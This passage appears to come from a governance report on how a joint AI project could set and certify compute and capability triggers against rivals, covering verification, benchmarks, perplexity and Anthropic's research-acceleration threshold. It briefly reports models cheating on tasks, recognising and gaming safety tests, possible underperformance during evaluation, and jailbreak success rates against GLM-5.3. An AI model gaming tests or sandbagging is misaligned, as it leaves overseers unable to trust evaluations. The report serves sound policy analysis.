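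Drafters could avoid part of this problem by basing the trigger on capacity instead of completed work. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban clusters above a set speed, 10^19 FLOP per second in one and 10^20 in the other. An assessor could certify that a rival has the chips and power to finish a 10^27 FLOP run within six months, and B could check much of the evidence itself. This would also settle whether planned compute counts, since the clause would no longer depend on when a run began. But a cloud company that rents out its chips could have the same capacity without planning to train anything, so a capacity trigger would produce many more false alarms if it suspended the vetoes by itself.

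### MIRI's treaty, where the parties accept inspection

Verification is easier when the parties agree to it, as they would under MIRI's proposed treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban's threshold is a little below the computing power used to train some well-known models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

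To enforce these limits, a coalition led by the United States and China would control the chips. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Officials would track new chips from the factory to a monitored site. Outside such sites, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

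At a monitored site, inspectors would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would have continuing physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant checks inside the chips. For approved training runs, they would also confirm that the developer used only permitted methods. Other proposals add cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and partial reruns of declared jobs to see whether the results match. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

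Verification is weakest for chips that the coalition never finds. A hundred H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 290 days inside a container that looks like many others. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, detection of hidden chips will fail well before controls on known ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a covert state project might defeat the treaty. They also want to restrict AI research, and think interviews could help enforce this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

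The joint project's trigger is a thousand times higher than the threshold in MIRI's ban, so the sites that matter to it are far easier to see. But the rival has signed nothing, so it can refuse an inspection without breaking any promise. A refusal also proves little, since a company might be protecting its trade secrets. The project could still copy the tracking of chip sales and the treaty's support for separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance. B has the same reason to want its own analysts, because it doesn't trust A to interpret the evidence alone.

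### What compute reveals about capability

Even if the assessor measures the rival's compute accurately, the members still need to know whether that amount is dangerous. Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that a compute threshold can miss a great deal. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, so its emergency power would not reach most of that year's Claude models.

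Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. An assessor judging a rival from outside could also overestimate its compute and certify a false alarm. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates, had guessed that one group of Claude models took about as much compute as 50,000 H100s would provide. After Kaplan's article, he thought 25,000 might be closer. Anyone could use those models and see their prices, while a secret military project would give an assessor much less evidence.

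In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. If frontier models need fewer chips than people thought, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to train one. Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, not all, so the strongest may have used more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10^26 operations. Even with newer methods three times as efficient, a developer would need about 10^26 to match it. On those figures, a threshold of 10^26 would only just catch a new model of that strength, and one of 10^27 would miss it by a factor of ten.

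### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, and modelled a model's capability C as

C = k log F + b,

where F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, since each family used the same methods throughout. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for the same capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

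The estimate ranges from no improvement to fiftyfold, and most of the uncertainty comes from k. One of Meta's model families implies a rate of four and another a rate of twenty. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best training methods for their time instead of the most capable ones, they estimated a ninefold improvement, with a range of 3 to 40. MIRI's treaty uses an older estimate of threefold.

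If the rate is g, a model that needs C₀ operations when the members sign the clause needs only C₀ / g^t after t years. At a sixfold rate, the requirement halves about every four and a half months and falls tenfold in just over fifteen months. Chips also improve, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the gain in performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. The last column below combines this gain with the sixfold rate for a developer that starts with H100s and wants to finish in 100 days.

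| Years after signing | Compute at 3× a year | At 6× | At 9× | Power needed at 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 376 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 39 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 0.4 MW |

On the central estimate, a model that would have set off a 10^27 trigger at signing could be trained without setting it off a few weeks later. Two years after signing, a developer could train the same model with less than 3% of the compute, at a site too small for satellites to find reliably. The threshold goes out of date first, and then the evidence to enforce a lower one becomes much harder to collect.

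These rates may overstate the danger from a small secret site. Ho and colleagues assume that better methods help equally at every scale, but many of them help large runs more. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which a technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A developer with few chips would then gain less than the average suggests. However, a single discovery can reduce the compute needed faster than a steady rate would predict. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

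Drafters could have an official lower the threshold as methods improve. The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires its Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms and hardware and to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, but it allows the Under Secretary only to raise the threshold. The Under Secretary must review it at least every two years to decide whether an increase is warranted, and any change takes at least 180 days to come into force. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it falls by a factor of 36 between reviews two years apart.

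The one-way power makes sense if the main worry is that the law will burden too many ordinary companies. Training runs have tended to grow, and as they grow, a fixed threshold catches more harmless models. A joint project would need to be able to raise or lower its threshold, and B would want a say in each change, since a lower threshold makes it easier to suspend B's veto.

### Compute as a first warning

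Although compute is a poor measure of danger, it may still be useful for deciding where to look. Kaplan, whose figures did much to weaken the case for compute thresholds, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A rival that wants to overtake the leading project has to do more than match last year's models. Better methods let it match those models with less compute, but the leader has many of the same methods and more chips. Unless the rival has found something others lack, it will probably need a large cluster.

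Compute also gives an early signal. A developer has to buy chips, arrange power and construct the building before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists. If A's partners had followed chip sales and construction for a year, they would have known about a 380 MW site long before A's intelligence service reported a run there. They could have spent those months learning who owned it and whether its chips were serving customers.

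This supports Koessler and colleagues' recommendation to use compute as a trigger for an inquiry, during which B and C could see the evidence. An inquiry does little harm if the alarm is false, so the members could set the threshold low and accept many alarms. But they could not lower it indefinitely. Adjusting for two years of sixfold annual progress would bring a 10^27 threshold down to 2.8 × 10^25, which ordinary commercial developers may cross routinely.

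The members might do better to use a relative trigger, which would open an inquiry when the rival's estimated computing capacity reached half of the project's own. Improvements that both sides shared would not change the ratio, so it would go out of date more slowly than a fixed number of operations. The trigger would still miss a rival with a better method and few chips. A, which supplies most of the project's chips, would also know more than B about the project's capacity.

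## Whether a rival's AI capabilities can be measured independently

A rival with a better method and few chips could avoid setting off a compute trigger, but testing its model would still show what the model can do. Whether outsiders can run such a test depends on how the rival releases its work. Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and test it. Others keep the model on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet. A developer can also keep its strongest model for its own staff. A rival about to gain a decisive lead would probably do that, because publishing the model would give away much of the lead.

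### Models that anyone can download

Much of the public evidence about Chinese models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to all nine beforehand so that it couldn't pick benchmarks by their results. DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on two of them, because one uses a dataset that few outsiders have seen and the other, PortBench, is an unpublished CAISI benchmark that requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. CAISI ran the model on cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced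 one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a mistake in the set-up.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model i a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

CAISI then finds the values that best fit the record of successes and failures, and reports capability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

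CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish suggested about two months. The choice of benchmarks therefore changed the estimate by six months. CAISI's stated margin of error, 28 points either way with 95% confidence, explains little of that difference, because 28 points correspond to about two weeks if 460 points correspond to eight months.

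CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates how this happens. The table compares the model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, with three American models. Scores are percentages, with standard errors.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |
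| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 1.8 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| ExploitBench (attack code) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |

Z.ai's model trails by 9 to 38 points in the last three rows, but anyone who saw only the first two would conclude that the company had caught up.

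Early estimates of GLM-5.2's abilities were also too high. A week after its release, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model had amazed the internet by matching Claude Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. A panel considering a declaration that week would have heard that the rival had caught up. CAISI published its assessment 22 days after the release and rated the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. In hacking, the nearest match was a model only four months older than GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise found that open-weight models lagged in hacking by four to seven months, depending on the type of test, down from six to ten months in 2025.

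Smaller choices in testing also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored the model at 21.4%, while a joint British and American assessment two weeks later scored it at 24%. A trigger set at 23% would have fired on the second official figure but not the first.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI's assessment of 17 September found a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the model's weights are public, so others can test it themselves. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers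 say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular got GLM-5.3 to complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Japan's AI safety institute also tested the model and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Japan is one of the founders in Forethought's design, so at least one likely partner could check an American finding itself.

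When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared in the NIST announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Lutnick had an interest in making a rival look weak, whereas in a joint project A would gain from making one look strong, since that would help it to set the vetoes aside. Partners could more easily discount political pressure in either direction if they could rerun the tests.

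Several assessors can still miss the same things. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another part of Irregular's work, in which the model reached correct answers by breaking the rules. An assessor who checked only the answers would have overrated it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. It also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a high score may reflect a rival's ability to copy the leader quickly rather than an ability to overtake it, and a test of the finished model can't distinguish the two.

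### Models available only as a service

Moonshot AI, also Chinese, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed a week after the release, on 23 July, and gave a useful but narrow measure of the model's abilities. Because of the model's "hosting setup", the institutes ran only a selection of their hacking tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models, which had taken more tests in more areas.

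Kimi K3 scored 32% on that benchmark, ExploitBench, and never gained full control of a target. The strongest models gained full control on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would perform against a real company.

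A result of one success in ten is hard to use as a trigger. A model with a true success rate of 10% will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and an assessor would then report that the model can't do the task. Seeing at least one success with 95% confidence would take 29 attempts. An assessor can run that many on its own servers, but a rival could limit how much anyone uses its service.

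Operating the service would give the rival other advantages. It could recognise a government tester's account and supply a weaker model, or block dangerous requests that its own staff can make freely. CAISI avoided the developers' services when it tested Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models, and noted that results on those services might differ. It also tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities, which a rival would be unlikely to arrange for a foreign government. The rival would also see every unpublished question sent to its service, so the assessor's best tests would become less useful each time they were used. A model may also perform below its ability in tests, and *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models have almost caught up with American ones in recognising when they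 are being tested.

Some of these problems are temporary. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An assessor could have first tested the model through Z.ai's service, then repeated the tests once the weights were out. But a developer with a more dangerous model might never release the weights.

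### Models that stay inside the company

CAISI's estimate of eight months compares released models. Suppose a rival's best public model is eight months behind the joint project's best, but the rival has also finished an internal model that is six months ahead of its public one. The real gap would then be two months, and no test of the public model would reveal it.

American companies have already produced a smaller gap of this kind. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues put the arrival of comparable public models about five months later. For most of that time, anyone who could test only public models would have underestimated the frontier. Trends in public models don't replace access to the restricted ones. UK AISI cautioned that it could not predict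 from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Outsiders who are given access can examine work that a company keeps private, as METR did at Anthropic in late 2026. An assessor without access has to rely on thefts, leaks and the model's effects in the world. A stolen copy of the weights would be as useful as a published one. A leaked chart of the rival's own test scores would be much less useful, since DeepSeek's published scores made its model look six months more advanced than CAISI found, and internal charts can be selective too. Effects in the world are even harder to trace to a particular model. The Chinese-linked hacking campaign that Gomez and colleagues examined used Anthropic's Claude Code, so an alarming attack from a rival's territory may not be evidence of what the rival's own models can do.

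A's intelligence service might have such evidence, and the panel should hear it. But someone has to judge what the evidence is worth, and no written score can replace that judgment.

### How quickly models overtake a benchmark

Even with full access, drafters have to choose a threshold score that will still be meaningful when the clause applies. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. A drafter who wanted a safely distant threshold might have chosen 20%, eight times that score. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported that three models had passed that threshold, with its Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3% and its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21% each.

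Older benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns 25%, lasted longer. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. A model can't legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Near that ceiling, the exam no longer distinguishes a good model from a much better one, and companies have stopped reporting it.

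A benchmark that nearly every model now passes can still show that a model has at least a certain ability, but it can't show that the model lacks a more dangerous one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that developers' safety policies depend on showing that a model lacks dangerous abilities, and that the tests able to show this are disappearing. B would need the same kind of evidence to argue that a rival is still harmless. One suggestion is to test models on problems that nobody has solved yet. Such tests have no answer key to leak, but nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is, so the members couldn't agree in advance on what a success should mean.

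### What a three-point error does to the date

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this by merging many benchmarks into one scale. When a benchmark wears out, harder ones take over. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rise in the best score at about 14 points a year. If the members set a trigger on this index, an error of e points moves the date of crossing by

12e / 14 months.

A three-point error therefore moves it by about two and a half months. In the five-member example, that is almost as long as the safety tests A wants to cut short.

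Suppose the trigger is at 170 and the rival's best model scores 163. At 14 points a year, the rival will cross the trigger in six months. If the true score is 166, it will cross in about three and a half months, and if it is 160, in about eight and a half. A project that planned around the six-month estimate could have its vetoes suspended about eleven weeks earlier or later than it expected.

An error of three points is realistic. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is nearly seven points wide, equal to about six months of progress, even though the model is public and many people have tested it, and the range for a secret model would be wider.

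The rate can also change. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before, with the acceleration in April 2024. Anyone projecting from the older rate would have expected scores to take almost twice as long to reach a given threshold. Scores also rise in jumps because models are released one at a time, so a single release can take a rival from safely below the threshold to well above it.

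### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Altman and Brockman's proposal of November 2026 to limit AI by perplexity looks like a way around the turnover of benchmarks, since there is always more text to predict. To compute perplexity, a tester shows the model a text of N words (in practice, pieces of words) and records the probability p that the model gave to each one before seeing it. The average error, called the loss, is

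L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

and perplexity is e^L. If a model gives every correct word a probability of one eighth, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. A developer that finds a better pretraining method would lower its models' perplexity without buying more chips, and a compute trigger would miss that developer.

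Kaplan agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Testers measure loss on the raw model, before reinforcement learning, so two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do. A developer that knew the test text could train a model on it to make the model look more capable, or deliberately make the model do worse on it to stay under a limit. Choosing different text wouldn't make the measure more complete, because Ivanov found much the same progress at fixed perplexity whether the text was code, web pages or other training data.

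For a joint project, the larger difficulty is access. The assessor needs the raw model and the probability it gives each word. A developer that publishes weights may publish only the finished version, a service may return only text, and a model kept inside the company gives outsiders nothing to measure. Pachocki released OpenAI's figures voluntarily, although he acknowledged that they show competitors where the company stands, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. A hostile rival would keep its figures secret for the same reason, or publish false ones. Perplexity might therefore help cooperating developers pace themselves, but it would add little to what outsiders know about a rival.

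### Writing a capability trigger

A capability trigger should use several tests. The clause could name five in different fields, keep at least two unpublished, and require the rival to reach the threshold on three. The assessor would fix the settings and the number of attempts beforehand, as CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks, and report how the result changes if any one test is left out. The threshold could be relative, such as a score within a set margin of the project's own best model on the same tests. Progress by everyone would then not set off the trigger, and the members could replace a test once their own model came close to full marks. B would also need to see the project's scores, since A could otherwise choose a weak model for the comparison.

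The clause should also state the margin of error and who bears it. NIST advises evaluators to state the statistical model behind their results, which would let B's experts check the margin. If the margin is three points either way, the members can require the bottom of the range to pass the line, or only the top. On the Epoch index, the choice makes a difference of six points, or about five months. A will want the top and B the bottom. They could use both, so that the top of the range opens an inquiry and the bottom suspends the vetoes. The inquiry would then start early, when a false alarm does little harm.

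The clause also needs a rule for when the assessor cannot get access to a rival's model. If an untested rival counts as below the line, it can avoid the trigger by keeping its model secret. If it counts as above, the vetoes lapse as soon as any developer is secretive, and B loses its veto without evidence that a rival has crossed the line. Under a better rule, the assessor would certify that it could not test the model, list what it tried and what evidence it has, and refer the question to the panel within a few days. The vetoes would stay in place until the panel decided. A rival close to a breakout is unlikely to let anyone test its best model, so the members should expect to rely on this rule more often than on test scores.

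## Who has certified AI triggers so far

If a rival keeps its best model secret, a joint project will depend on whoever judges the remaining evidence. AI companies and the US government have already written conditions into their rules and contracts that someone must judge to have been met. None of these conditions suspends a partner's veto, but they show who usually decides and how much others get to see.

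### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to relax those requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", as it put it when announcing the change. OpenAI must first confirm that the release has changed the level of danger. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

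The main argument for the clause is that a safeguard does less good once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The danger is that the least careful company sets the level of safeguards for everyone, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause in particular. Suppose a rival's safeguards block 40% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's block 95%. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 50% and still block more than the rival, and so could every other company with a similar clause. The condition on overall risk should prevent so large a drop, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition too. Its internal safety advisers make a recommendation, its leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI kept the framework as its foundation when it later wrote a separate document to meet Californian and European rules.

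Outsiders could check part of OpenAI's finding if the rival had published its weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

Anthropic's change of February 2026 also concerned rivals. The company had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. An executive explained that such unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In the current version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic worries that careful developers will pause while careless ones set the pace, but acknowledges that this "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up its trigger because of what it expected rivals to do, and nobody had to certify that any rival had done it. Many outsiders who follow the company closely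 concluded that it had broken its commitments, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on evidence about competitors. If it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary.

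OpenAI's safeguards stay in place if it can't confirm what a rival has done, but neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if the company can't tell how close its rivals are or how safe their models are. A rival's secrecy therefore weakens Anthropic's commitments, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Anthropic's policy also has a safeguard that drafters could copy. Normally the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", who oversees the policy, approve each risk report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and explain how the comparison affected its decision. Under a similar rule in a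 joint project, A would need more signatures whenever its main argument was about the rival.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

A model counts as "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. In November 2026 the company announced that it had met this threshold. This is the best-documented case so far of a developer certifying an AI trigger.

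There are two ways to meet it. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities improving twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

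Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of g each year, it would grow by g². Anthropic's example is a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, which together make a ninefold increase in a normal year and an 81-fold increase in a year at double the rate. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, because twice the input doesn't always produce twice the progress.

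The word "expect" lets the trigger apply before a doubled rate of progress can be clearly measured, but it then relies on the company's own forecast. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so doubling that rate would add only 3.5 extra points in three months. An assessor could easily miss that increase, which is half the width of Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro. The extra 14 points after a year would be hard to miss, but by then the developer would already have had a year of doubled progress.

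Anthropic had been moving its triggers towards judgment for some time. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold, partly because its most accurate tests kept changing. It revised the research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision excluded cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be far slower without AI. The company said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

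#### What the August report left out

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, assessed its models as of 15 July, a week after the revised threshold took effect. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic wrote there that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

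METR, the outside evaluator, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism seems fair, since nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

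Anthropic's previous report, from February, had received a worse review. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and to an argument that overlooked that substantial acceleration could occur before full automation.

#### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR then examined the acceleration itself. It kept a small team inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. METR saw test scores for unreleased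 models but did not ask to try them, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figures behind that judgment vary a lot.

| Measure | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
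| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Staff votes on their own productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times |

METR treated the staff votes, which came from informal polls, as very loose evidence. The votes also measured how much faster staff worked rather than how much faster research progressed, and these differ because a researcher who sets up experiments twelve times faster still has to wait for training runs.

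Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of public models alone fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including the scores of unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend, and raised the index estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anyone who tracks a rival only by its public releases could therefore miss an acceleration already under way.

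The cause was harder to establish than the speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. A rough calculation shows why this affects the threshold. If progress is r times as fast as before and AI is responsible for a share s of the increase, then compared with a world without AI's help it is

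r / [1 + (1 − s)(r − 1)]

times as fast. With r = 2 and s = 0.8, the result is about 1.7. On that reading, METR's central figures fall short of doubling the rate that Anthropic would expect without AI, even though they double the historical rate. To reach 2 on both comparisons, r would have to be about 2.7, still within the range that METR would not find surprising. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the same report and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold looked already crossed. Careful readers could disagree because of the wording as well as the data.

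Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, since they can't see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. Anthropic said the redactions targeted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

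The reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of how one laboratory sped up its research would help others do the same. The same reason would apply in a joint project whose members competed in other work. B might accept a certificate from an assessor it trusted, but it could not show its own parliament why it had given up its veto.

#### Met on expectation

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. An earlier version of the filing had said only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. A day before the announcement, Anthropic had published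 the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document on the model's abilities and safety, which said the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

METR's access may have made it harder for Anthropic to delay the finding, but METR had no power to make the finding itself. The policy leaves that decision to the company, and different managers could have concluded from the same evidence that the trigger had not yet been met.

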